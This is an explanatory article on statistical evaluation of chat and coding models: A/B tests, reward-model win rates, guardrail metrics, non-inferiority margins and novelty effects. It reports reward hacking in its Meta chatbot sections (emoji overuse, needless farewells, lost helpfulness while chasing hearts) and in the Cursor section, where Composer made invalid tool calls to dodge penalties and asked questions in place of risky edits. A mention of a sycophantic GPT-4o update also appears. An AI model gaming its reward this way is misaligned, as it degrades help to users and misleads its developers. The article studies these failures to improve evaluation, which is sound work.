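Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. It sets no limit on the number of variants, whereas *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended allowing perhaps three at a time and publishing every score. However, once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or keep the score secret. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

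### Meta's character chatbots

Meta's programme for training chat characters is an example of a team repeatedly improving a model against its own measurements. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the model, starting from Llama 3.1. They tested the first seven internally, launched the product to the public in July 2024, and deployed the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025.

For each version, the team collected recent conversations, had annotators compare replies, retrained the reward models on the annotators' choices, and used those models to train the chat model. After internal tests, the team ran a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm.

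The internal tests before the launch went well. Human judges preferred the third version to OpenAI's GPT-4o 37.4% of the time, and the seventh version 46.2% of the time. Small A/B tests of versions two to four also showed gains, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

Seven of the eight later versions also raised engagement. The eleventh raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%, and the fourteenth raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. The paper's summary gives the largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These are the best of eight results, so they are likely to be somewhat too high. But Nie and colleagues also report the failure, which makes their account more credible than a launch post that reports a single success. They also note that some gains came from new features, such as letting the characters generate images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7%.

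The twelfth version was the one that failed. Its reward-model win rate on user traffic was 70.7%, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. On internal traffic, from contractors, researchers and content specialists, its win rate was only 43.7%. The model had also started using far more emoji.

Nie and colleagues conclude that the chat model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned to raise its reward-model score in ways that did not carry over to people's preferences. Their other results support this. In one test, a reward model trained on data up to November 2024 agreed with annotators on only 54.6% of the next batch of choices from live chats, where guessing would score 50%. A chat model trained heavily to score well on such a reward model could easily learn its mistakes.

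Meta then adopted a rule that reward-model win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%, though the paper elsewhere gives the limit as 70%. The next three versions stayed under 65%, and engagement rose again.

This is weak evidence for a ceiling of 65% in particular. The successful versions had win rates between about 50% and 65%, and the failure had 70.7%, so the results fit a ceiling of 66% or 70% just as well. Even if win rates had nothing to do with failure, there would be a one in eight chance that the only failure was the version with the highest win rate. The three later successes add little evidence, because if every version had a seven in eight chance of success with or without the rule, three in a row would happen about 67% of the time.

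The team also made several changes at once, any of which could explain the recovery. The twelfth version seems to have used predictions of users' reactions directly in reinforcement learning, which the team then stopped doing. The team also changed its instructions to annotators and its training data to reduce the emoji. Because Meta keeps retraining its reward models, a 65% win rate may not mean the same thing from one version to the next.

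The ceiling is still a sensible alarm, since a false alarm leads only to extra checking or a smaller training step. Disagreement between user and internal traffic may be a better one, because a win rate below 50% on one set of conversations and above 70% on another is a clear sign that something is wrong, wherever the ceiling is set. To find the right ceiling, Meta could train several models from the same starting point to win rates of 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, and run A/B tests on all of them.

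### Rounded buttons and Bing's ad headlines

Biswas, Abell and Chacko, whose advertising study had the uneven split of impressions, also ran a properly randomised test of button shapes on a company's website. They reported that rounded buttons got 55% more clicks than square ones. Over 919 visits, the square version got about 32 clicks and the rounded one about 53. The p-value was 0.037, and the 95% interval for the lift ran from 3% to 147%.

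Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the much larger websites of SeaWorld Orlando and two Norwegian shops. They decided in advance how long to run each test. Before the first results came in, they polled 87 people with A/B testing experience. The median prediction was a lift of 0.1%, and the highest was 8.2%.

| Test of rounded buttons | Sample | Lift in clicks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
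| Biswas, Abell and Chacko | 919 visits | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million users | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG (Norway) | 2.3 million users | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs (Norway) | 2.0 million users | 0.73% | 0.09 |

Together, the three new tests gave a lift of 0.21%, with a p-value of 0.08. Rounded buttons may have a tiny effect, but even these tests were too small to confirm it.

The winner's curse explains the original result well. With only 919 visits, an observed lift had to be about 50% to be significant. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if the true lift had been 2%, a significant result from a test of this size would have exaggerated it by a factor of about 28 on average, to 56%. The original study reported almost exactly that lift.

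The original website no longer existed, so the new tests ran on other websites. They also counted clicks on other buttons instead of the original "Contact Us" button. Kohavi and colleagues doubt that these changes could explain such a large difference in results. They are probably right, since the three new results were all under 1% even though the websites differed considerably.

However, a surprisingly large gain is sometimes real. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook describes how a Bing employee suggested in 2012 lengthening the headlines of the search engine's ads by adding text from the line below. Managers gave the idea low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tried it. Within hours, an automatic alarm went off because revenue was suspiciously high, but the increase was real.

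Such alarms usually indicate a mistake, such as charging advertisers twice. In another Bing test, a bug had raised revenue while making search results worse. In this case, the team found no mistake, and the change had raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly harming the main measures of user experience. Bing repeated the test several times over a long period, and the gain persisted.

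The gains from the rounded buttons and the ad headlines both looked too good to be true at first. Bing had a much larger sample, but running the test again settled both cases. The headline change proved to be one of Bing's most valuable ideas, while the rounded buttons made almost no difference, so a team that either dismissed or believed every surprising gain would have been wrong about one of them.

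### Checking a surprising gain

The team should check the logs first, because a fault there can make all the later analysis worthless. They should compare the number of users in each arm with the plan, and check whether the split stayed steady throughout the test. The Wikimedia Foundation once tested rounded corners on its donation box and measured a 15% fall. Its staff thought this was implausibly large, as a 15% rise would also have been, and asked an outside statistician to look. According to Kohavi and colleagues, a bug had made the treatment arm's share of the data fluctuate between 50% and 100%.

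Next, the team should read a random sample of wins and losses, without knowing which model wrote which answer, and look for a habit that could explain the result, such as a new opening line or constant praise. The sample should be large enough to reveal habits that appear in only a small share of answers. Nie and colleagues found that their model overused "OMG", apparently in about 4% of its replies. Someone who read 50 replies would expect to see it twice and might think nothing of it, but someone who read 200 would expect to see it about eight times.

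The team should then split the results by things it knew about users before the test, such as language, device and frequency of use. A real improvement can be larger for some groups, but if the whole gain comes from one version of the phone app, a logging fault is more likely. Small differences between groups mean little. With 1,000 comparisons divided equally among ten groups, each group's win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so one or two groups will often look unusual by chance.

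If the gain survives these checks, the team should run the test again on fresh users or prompts, with the model, the main metric and the length of the test fixed in advance. The new test should be large enough to detect a smaller gain than the first test showed. When researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, in work published in 2015, the average effect was half the original size. A team that saw a 54% win rate should plan to detect 52%, which takes about 4,900 independent comparisons instead of 1,200.

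The team should report the estimate from the second test, even if it is disappointing. Suppose the first test gave a win rate of 54% and the second, with 4,900 comparisons, gives 51.5%. The second test's 95% interval runs from 50.1% to 52.9%, so the new model is probably better, but by much less than the first test suggested. Averaging the two estimates would bring back some of the bias, because the team ran the second test only after the first had come out well. Running a third test in the hope of a better number would also bring back some of the bias, unless the team reports the second and third tests together.

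## Choosing guardrail metrics and setting their limits

A bug in a Bing experiment once gave users very poor search results but improved two metrics that Microsoft's executives wanted to raise. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explained in their 2012 paper that people searched again when they couldn't find what they wanted, and clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant next to such bad results. Both gains were real, so a larger sample would only have strengthened the apparent case for keeping the bug.

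### Bing's overall evaluation criterion

A team's overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the metric, or weighted set of metrics, that it chooses in advance to decide whether a change is an improvement. Bing wanted a larger share of all web searches, so queries per user seemed a natural choice. To see what was wrong with it, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

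queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each arm, so that number can't help to choose between versions. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a fall can mean that people found their answers sooner or that they gave up. Sessions per user is the metric to raise, since satisfied people come back with new questions, and Bing made it a key part of its overall evaluation criterion (OEC).

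Suppose each user of a search engine has 10 sessions a month, with two queries per session. A bug raises queries per session to 2.4 and lowers sessions per user to 9.5. Monthly queries per user rise 14%, from 20 to 22.8, although people use the search engine less often.

A team can still pursue revenue if it limits the harm to users. According to Bing, it tested a feature meant to raise revenue per user without harming the main engagement metrics. The feature added links, which raised revenue but took up more of the page, and engagement fell. The team then showed fewer ads per query to offset the added space. Engagement recovered, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year.

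Sessions per user is hard to measure precisely. A longer test usually narrows a confidence interval because more users join, but Kohavi and colleagues found that for this metric the variation between users grew faster than the average, which cancelled out the benefit. A team that wants a narrower interval therefore needs more users each day. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) add in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that few experiments move the metric significantly and that even Bing lacks the traffic to measure it precisely. One change that did move it, tested on 3.8 million affected users, blocked malware that inserted ads into Bing's pages.

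A chatbot's messages per conversation, like a search engine's queries per session, can rise because the answers got worse. Sessions per user is a better metric, but it is less reliable for a chatbot than for a search engine. Someone may return because yesterday's answer was useful, because yesterday's code doesn't work, or because they have stopped talking to their friends. Even a sensible overall evaluation criterion (OEC) therefore needs guardrails.

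### Checks on the experiment and protection for users

A guardrail metric is a metric that a change must not worsen by more than a set amount, no matter how much it improves the overall evaluation criterion (OEC). *Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* (2020), a chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook, distinguishes trust-related guardrails, which detect violations of an experiment's assumptions, from organisational ones, which protect the business. For an AI model, organisational guardrails should protect users too.

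The two kinds of failure call for different responses. If the split of users between arms is wrong, the team can't trust any of the results and has to repair the test. If accuracy falls, the test may be sound and the model worse.

Some faults affect both arms and so don't appear in a comparison between them. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a Microsoft News test in which a configuration error removed the search box for everyone in the experiment. The two arms looked alike, and the team found the fault only by comparing them with users outside the test. A mistake in the developer's instructions to both versions of a chatbot could go unnoticed in the same way.

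Teams should not choose their guardrails separately for each test, because they will tend to leave out the ones they don't expect to matter. Microsoft computes a core set for every experiment on a product. Spotify's *Guardrail metric* reports that 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the company's mobile home screen in 2025, with shared guardrails that teams couldn't skip. The worst failures need a faster response than a weekly report. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* (2021) recommends shutting down seriously harmful tests automatically, as the company did when a bug sent some Bing users to an error page.

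### Guardrails for post-training

A reasonable set of guardrail metrics for a new chat model would cover accuracy, sycophancy, unsafe compliance, needless refusal, signs of user dependence, and speed. Developers can easily overlook one of these. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI had no sycophancy test when it released its flattering GPT-4o update.

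| Guardrail | How to measure it | How a model can pass without being better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Experts check the claims in a random sample of answers | It makes fewer claims, or hedges all of them |
| Sycophancy | Testers ask each question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user, and count the answers that change | It disagrees with users even when they are right |
| Unsafe compliance | Testers send harmful requests and count the answers that give real help | It refuses anything that sounds dangerous |
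| Needless refusal | Testers send harmless requests that sound dangerous and count refusals | It replies politely but too vaguely to be useful |
| Signs of dependence | Clinicians or a classifier look for people who are giving up relationships or obligations for the chatbot | It suggests seeing friends while still encouraging the attachment |
| Speed | The system times the first word and the complete answer | It opens with filler, or leaves out useful content |

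Most of these shortcuts make another metric worse, so the metrics work best in combination. Suppose the old model makes ten claims per answer and the new one makes five, and 10% of each model's claims are wrong. Errors per answer have halved, but the claims are no more reliable and the user gets half as much information. Counting correct claims per answer would reveal the drop, from 9 to 4.5. Similarly, a sycophancy test should include questions on which the user is right, and any report of the unsafe compliance rate should include the needless refusal rate.

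Refusals have become harder to count because models now often give partial answers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a training method called safe completions, which may lead a model to answer in general terms and leave out detail that could be unsafe. If someone asks which household cleaners they must not mix, a vague paragraph about safety doesn't help them, but it wouldn't count as a refusal. Graders should therefore judge whether the answer lets the person do what they were trying to do.

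Signs of dependence are probably the hardest to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes looking for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened attachment. When clinicians rated the model's responses on this and other mental health topics as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Guessing would give 50% if the two ratings were equally common. Differences between raters could therefore be mistaken for differences between models, so the same raters should judge both models without knowing which is which.

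### Training a model to attract hearts

Han and colleagues measured helpfulness and safety while they trained Meta's chatbot to attract heart reactions, so their study shows what can get worse when hearts increase. They wanted a user signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in days 8 to 14. Users whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

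The analysis allowed for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images. But nobody assigned hearts at random, and people who leave them may be people who already like the product. The link is also very weak at a realistic scale. Hearts are so rare that a 28% lift is a rise of only 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02% even if hearts directly caused people to stay.

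Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had received hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. This correlation is strong, but it is with hearts, not retention. Also, none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how reliable the score would be once a model had learned to raise it.

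For the main experiment, they trained three models with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on hearts.

| Model | Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts may be due to chance, because its interval barely excludes zero even before adjusting for repeat users. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in the moderate and aggressive models.

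The helpfulness figures seem to be changes in a reward model's average score, so their size is hard to interpret. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding 10 to every score would change the percentage fall without changing any predicted preference. The ratio between the two falls is still meaningful. The aggressive model gained about three times as many extra hearts as the moderate one, but its helpfulness score fell four times as much, which suggests that each additional heart came with a larger loss of helpfulness. It would have been much easier to set a limit on a win rate against the baseline, with annotators judging helpfulness.

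The farewells came from the training data, in which people often left a heart as they ended a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. In one example, the moderate model said goodbye in reply to a greeting. The aggressive model repeated its farewells when a user typed gibberish. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

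However, the farewells probably explain little of the gain. If an extra "bye" doubles a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of messages with one from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to total hearts. Longer answers don't explain the gain either, because length changed by 2% or less. Most of the gain presumably came from the more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, and some users may have enjoyed those conversations more.

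The study's introduction says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The paper also reports no visible reward hacking in the moderate model, although its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled. Setting limits before the experiment would have left less room for such judgements. Han and colleagues suggest a better design for future training, which would reward a reply for being likely to receive a heart only if its helpfulness score is high.

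### How Cursor's coding model avoided penalties

Cursor makes a code editor with its own coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on live users' behaviour and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B testing, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The post gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

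Training on live users also taught Composer two ways to avoid penalties. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The model often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid, so Composer avoided the lower reward it would have received for failing the task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

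The other method was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it risked a lower reward by making a bad edit but not by asking a clarifying question. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. This is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often the model did it, and the editing rate began to fall steeply. Cursor was monitoring that rate, so it noticed the fall and changed the reward.

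The share of edits that users keep could not have revealed this problem, and might even have improved. Suppose users make 50 easy requests and 50 hard ones, and keep 90% of the edits on easy requests and 50% on hard ones. A model that attempts everything has 70 of its 100 edits kept, or 70%. A model that asks questions instead of editing on all the hard requests has 45 of its 50 edits kept, or 90%, but users have 25 fewer edits they can use. Edits per request would be a good guardrail here.

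Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get things done and will object. This is plausible for coding, where bad work often fails visibly. It is less convincing for Meta's chatbot, whose users left more hearts as its helpfulness score fell.

### Non-inferiority margins

Suppose a new model's accuracy is 0.4 percentage points below the old one's, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The drop is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.4. If a one-point loss would matter, the team can't conclude from this test that accuracy held steady, because the test hasn't ruled out a loss of that size.

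Collecting less data makes it easier to report "no significant decline", because a wide enough interval will include zero even if the model is much worse. A team that accepts this result as a pass is therefore most likely to approve a harmful model when it has collected the least data. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* contrasts this approach with requiring evidence that any harm is within a set tolerance.

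A non-inferiority test is stricter. The team sets a margin in advance, the largest loss it would tolerate, and the new model passes only if the whole confidence interval is better than that margin.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | Significant decline? | Passes with a one-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.4 | −1.2 to +0.4 | No | No |
| 0.0 | 0.6 | −1.2 to +1.2 | No | No |
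| −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 to +0.4 | No | Yes |
| −0.4 | 0.15 | −0.7 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, accuracy has almost certainly fallen, but by less than the team said it would tolerate. Spotify would not release such a change. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the company's rule, which requires a significant gain on at least one success metric, a pass on every guardrail's non-inferiority test, no significant decline on any metric and no failed check of the experiment itself. The ban on significant declines is rather strict for a very large test, in which even a trivial loss becomes significant. A team that has decided half a point doesn't matter has little reason to block a release over it, though it should record the loss.

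Stitch Fix's *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?* (2019) takes its advice on choosing a margin from the rules for clinical trials, where the margin should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Spotify's *Guardrail metrics with non-inferiority margins* adds that the team should consider how variable the metric is and how many users it can expect. Those factors are sensible to consider when planning the size of a test, but they are a poor reason to widen the margin, because a two-point loss of accuracy is no more acceptable when the test is small.

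Narrow margins require many test questions. If both models answer 80% of questions correctly, a test with a margin of one percentage point needs about 25,000 independent questions per model to have an 80% chance of passing the new model. Giving both models the same questions would reduce this number. For rare failures, the margin should be relative to the old model's rate. If the old model complies with 0.5% of harmful requests, a one-point margin would allow that rate to triple.

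Small losses can also add up. Spotify's *What are Longitudinal Guardrails?* gives the example of 50 experiments that each slow an app by 5 milliseconds. Each one passes because its control arm already includes the earlier delays, but together they add a quarter of a second. Frequent retraining makes this more serious. If a model were released every five hours and each release lost 0.01 points of accuracy, it would lose a full point in three weeks, though the loss from each release would be too small for a single test to detect. Comparing every tenth or hundredth version with a fixed older model would catch the drift.

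### Many guardrails at once

Suppose a team watches 20 independent guardrails for significant declines, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the new model changes nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Most harmless models would then set off an alarm, and the team would soon learn to ignore them. The team could lower the chance of a false alarm to 0.25% per guardrail, which would bring the total back to about 5%. But a decline would then have to reach 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.6 to set off an alarm, and the team would miss more real harm. It is usually better to keep the sensitive alarm and repeat the measurement on fresh prompts or users, because a false alarm has only a 5% chance of occurring again.

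Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. A model has to pass every test, so adding tests gives a harmful model no extra chances, and Schultzberg and colleagues show that the significance level needs no correction. But each added test is another one that a good model can fail. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a harmless model will pass all ten only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time.

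The proposed solution is to divide the 20% risk of rejecting a good model among the tests. With ten guardrails and one success metric, each test can carry a risk of 20% ÷ 11, or about 1.8%, so each needs about 98% power. That takes roughly twice the sample needed for 80% power. A team that can't collect that much data should keep strict margins for the few harms it cares about most and use the other metrics only as alarms.

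Schultzberg reports that guardrails trigger rollbacks in 42% of Spotify's experiments. The figure doesn't separate real harm from false alarms, but it suggests that a developer whose guardrails never stop a release may have set them too loosely.

### Rare harms

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculated that this was 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs, but if a new model made them 20% more common, another 112,000 people would show them each week.

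A test to detect that rise has to distinguish 0.07% from 0.084%. For 80% power, the number of users needed in each arm is

n = 2.8² × (0.0007 × 0.9993 + 0.00084 × 0.99916) ÷ 0.00014² ≈ 616,000.

At that size, the control arm would have about 430 affected users on average, and the treatment arm about 520. With 10,000 users per arm, the control arm would average seven, and the test could reliably detect only about a tripling of the rate. A product with a million users has too few for an adequate test, even if all of them are included.

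The calculation also assumes that the developer can identify every affected user without error. If a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 1.06% of users in the control arm, most of them by mistake. A 20% rise in the true rate will increase this only to 1.07%, and detecting that difference would take about 11 million users per arm. Clinicians could remove many of the mistakes by reviewing the flagged conversations, but they would have thousands to read.

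Gradual release doesn't fully protect users from rare faults. Microsoft advises starting with about 1% of traffic and increasing the share in steps, which limits the damage from an obvious fault. But the early steps have the fewest users and so the least power to detect a rare fault. A live test also detects a harm only after it has happened to some users.

Small live tests therefore need to be run alongside targeted evaluations, which use prompts or whole conversations likely to provoke the failure. If the old model responds badly to 30% of them, detecting a 20% relative rise, to 36%, takes only about 960 independent conversations per model. OpenAI runs such evaluations before release because the relevant conversations are rare in ordinary use. It has published results from both these evaluations and live traffic for an update to GPT-5.

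| Type of conversation | Unsatisfactory responses on the hard test, before and after | Relative fall on the hard test | Estimated relative fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

Both kinds of evidence indicate that the update helped. But on two of the three topics, the hard test showed a larger improvement than live traffic did, so it is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. Both columns also depend on OpenAI's definitions of a good response.

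The choice of conversations can also favour the new model. OpenAI built its tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A developer can correct for this by adding conversations chosen without looking at either model's answers, including some written by people who have looked for the new model's weaknesses.

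## Telling lasting gains from novelty and primacy effects

A new model can win a fair test, pass its guardrails and still lose most of its advantage within a month. A novelty effect is an early gain that fades as users get used to a change, for example when a chatbot's jokes become familiar. A primacy effect is an early disadvantage that shrinks as existing users adapt. For example, someone who learned to spell out every step for the old model may get clumsy answers from the new one until they drop the habit. Primacy effects in this sense are unrelated to position bias.

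A one-off side-by-side comparison can't detect either effect, because each judge reacts to a pair of answers only once, and adding judges just collects more first impressions. To see a change over time, a developer has to observe the same people repeatedly, either during an A/B test or by asking them to compare the models again after a month of use.

### How a fading gain distorts the average

Suppose a new model raises the share of users who return the next day by 6 percentage points at first, and the gain then decays towards 1 point with a time constant of five days. After t days, the gain is

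1 + 5 × e^(−t/5).

Every five days, the temporary part shrinks to 37% of its previous size.

| Period | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | 3.7 |
| Week 2 | 1.7 |
| Week 3 | 1.2 |
| Week 4 | 1.0 |
| All four weeks | 1.9 |

A one-week test would show a gain almost four times the lasting one. Averaging over four weeks gives a closer figure, but it is still nearly double the lasting gain because it includes the first week. The last week's data alone show the lasting gain correctly.

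A primacy effect biases the result the other way. If the new model starts 2 points behind and climbs towards a 3-point lead at the same speed, its average gain is 0.3 points in the first week but 3.0 in the fourth. A team that stopped after a week would probably conclude that the new model made no difference.

### Trends that come from chance

Kohavi and colleagues reported in their 2012 paper that most suspected novelty and primacy effects at Microsoft were not real. They plot the cumulative effect, the average over all days so far, for an A/A test, in which both groups get the same experience. The effect began well below zero and rose for four days, and a straight line through the points would have crossed zero on the fifth day. A team hoping for a new feature to succeed would have taken such a rise as a sign that users were getting used to it. The effect later settled around zero.

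A cumulative result can appear to trend even when the true effect is constant, because its error is large in the first few days. Suppose a test runs for 21 days and gains the same number of users each day. The first day's standard error is √21, or about 4.6, times the final one, so the final 95% band extends only 1.96 ÷ 4.6 = 0.43 first-day standard errors either side of the true effect. By chance alone, the cumulative result has a 67% probability of falling outside that band after one day, 55% after two days and 26% after a week. As more ordinary days dilute an extreme start, the cumulative line drifts back towards the true effect.

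Kohavi and colleagues also looked for tests in which novelty or primacy had reversed a significant effect into a significant one in the opposite direction, and found none. Significant effects more often grew. The researchers therefore see little point in extending a test that is still significantly negative after a couple of weeks.

This is good advice for a team that wants to rescue a losing model, but it is less reassuring about a winning one. Their search would have missed a gain that fell from 6 points to 1, because its sign never changed. They do report some real novelty effects. When MSN made its Hotmail link open in a new tab, users were probably surprised and clicked it several times, although some of the gain lasted.

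However, *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018), which draws on thousands of experiments at LinkedIn, reports many novelty effects, most of which the teams had not expected. They were most common with big changes that users explore in the first days, with notifications, and with recommendations drawn from a small pool. A new chat model is a big change, so a test of one is probably more likely to show a novelty effect than a typical Bing test.

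### Looking for a real change during the test

The simplest check is to plot each day's difference between the arms, with its own confidence interval, instead of the cumulative average. LinkedIn's system fits two curves to the daily differences, one proportional to 1/t^0.35 and the other to 1/t², where t is the day of the test. By day seven the first has fallen by about half and the second by 98%, so together they can match either a gradual or a sudden decline. Tests that start on a weekend can produce a similar pattern, because weekend users behave differently. Comparing whole weeks avoids this.

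A plot by calendar date can also hide a novelty effect, because people who join the test late are still in their first days with the new model. Plotting by days since each user's first exposure fixes this, but Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Novelty and Primacy* that the users with the most days of exposure are likely to be the most loyal. If loyal users like the new model more than others do, the gain will seem to grow even if no user's preference has changed.

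Another check is to compare new users with existing ones. New users have no habits from the old version, so they can't show a primacy effect, and both versions are equally new to them, so novelty gives neither an advantage. If the new model gains 1 point among new users and 4 among existing ones, it is reasonable to suspect a novelty effect. But the two groups may want different things, and new users of a chatbot may have habits from years of using a competitor's model.

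Teams can also drop the first week of data. Kohavi and colleagues suggest this because the difference between arms usually stabilises after a week. In the worked example, it would cut the four-week estimate from 1.9 points to 1.3. Dropping the first week works only if the difference stabilises quickly.

Sadeghi and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, developed a formal test that needs no change to the experiment. They subtract the control arm's change over time from the treatment arm's:

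user learning = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

T and C are the averages for the treatment and control arms, each measured in an early period and a later one. User learning is the change in T minus the change in C, so anything that affects both arms equally cancels out. Suppose the share of control users who return the next day falls from 60% in week 1 to 58% in week 4, while the treatment share falls from 63.7% to 59.0%. User learning is then −4.7 − (−2.0) = −2.7 points, which means the new model's lead has shrunk by 2.7 points.

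The method assumes that the lead would have stayed constant if users had learned nothing. A model that is especially good at homework would lose some of its lead when the school term ended, and the formula would count that as user learning. Sadeghi and colleagues think large biases of this kind are rare, and recommend running the test longer or repeating it at another time of year.

Their estimator worked well on an MSN test in which a button that had led to Outlook.com opened the Mail app instead. Clicks rose by 28% on that button and by 27% on the one next to it, but the gain shrank rapidly each day. Users had probably kept clicking because they expected Outlook.com, and some may have tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying people, and the estimator confirmed the decline in total clicks (p = 0.008).

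Another of their examples is harder to interpret. The first time people opened an app after an update, it showed them a special page about its new features instead of the regular page. Views of the regular page fell by 5.1% in the first three days, but by the end of the third week the drop was 1.2% and no longer statistically significant. The estimator detected user learning, but users may not have learned anything, since the effect could fade simply because the special page appeared only once. The estimator can detect that an effect has changed, but the team still has to work out why.

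### Google's experiments on user learning

Google wanted to know whether showing people more ads teaches them to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why a long A/B test was not enough. Users' behaviour during the test reflects both what they have learned and the page in front of them. The effect of the page varies with the seasons and with other changes to the product, and this variation can easily be larger than the effect of learning.

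They solved this by giving both arms the same version after the test. Users in both arms then saw identical pages, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from what they had seen before. They also ran an A/A comparison before the test to check that the arms started out alike.

A chatbot developer could do this with little extra work by continuing to track the two original arms after launching the new model to everyone. In the worked example, people who have had the model for four weeks get a lasting gain of 1 point, while those who have just received it start with a gain of 6. The experienced users' return rate would therefore start about 5 points lower, and the difference would fade over the next two or three weeks. Switching both arms to the old model would be harder to interpret, because people in one arm would be losing a model they had grown used to.

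This method gives no result until the test is over, so Google added a second comparison. Each day it picked a fresh random set of users who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. It compared them with users who had seen the new version for weeks, which let it measure users' learning while the test was still running. Across ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves, at similar speeds. Each study usually took about three months.

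*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen. This finding led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, with good results for both users and the business, although a short test might well have favoured more ads.

Comparing experienced users with newcomers on the same day keeps seasonal effects out of the comparison, but it divides the users into more groups. Sadeghi and colleagues compare their estimator with a design in which another group switches to the new version in each period. For four weekly periods, that design needs five groups. If a user's behaviour in different weeks has a correlation of 0.5, the design needs 2.5 times as many users as their estimator to reach the same precision.

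### Carryover

The lasting differences that Google wanted to measure can distort a team's next experiment, an effect called carryover. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Bing experiment that began with a 7-day A/A test, followed by a 47-day A/B test and then more than three weeks in which both arms had the same version again. The difference in sessions per user disappeared only around the third week after the A/B test ended. With the Bing bug mentioned earlier, a difference remained after three months.

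Carryover effects may be larger for chatbots than for search engines, because chatbot users change how they write prompts and what they trust the model to do. Even if the old model is quickly restored, users' old behaviour does not immediately return.

### Longer tests and long-run holdouts

A longer test gives a changing effect time to settle, but, as Bing found with sessions per user, it does not always give a more precise estimate. The confidence interval for a percentage lift has a width roughly proportional to

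(standard deviation ÷ mean) ÷ √(number of users).

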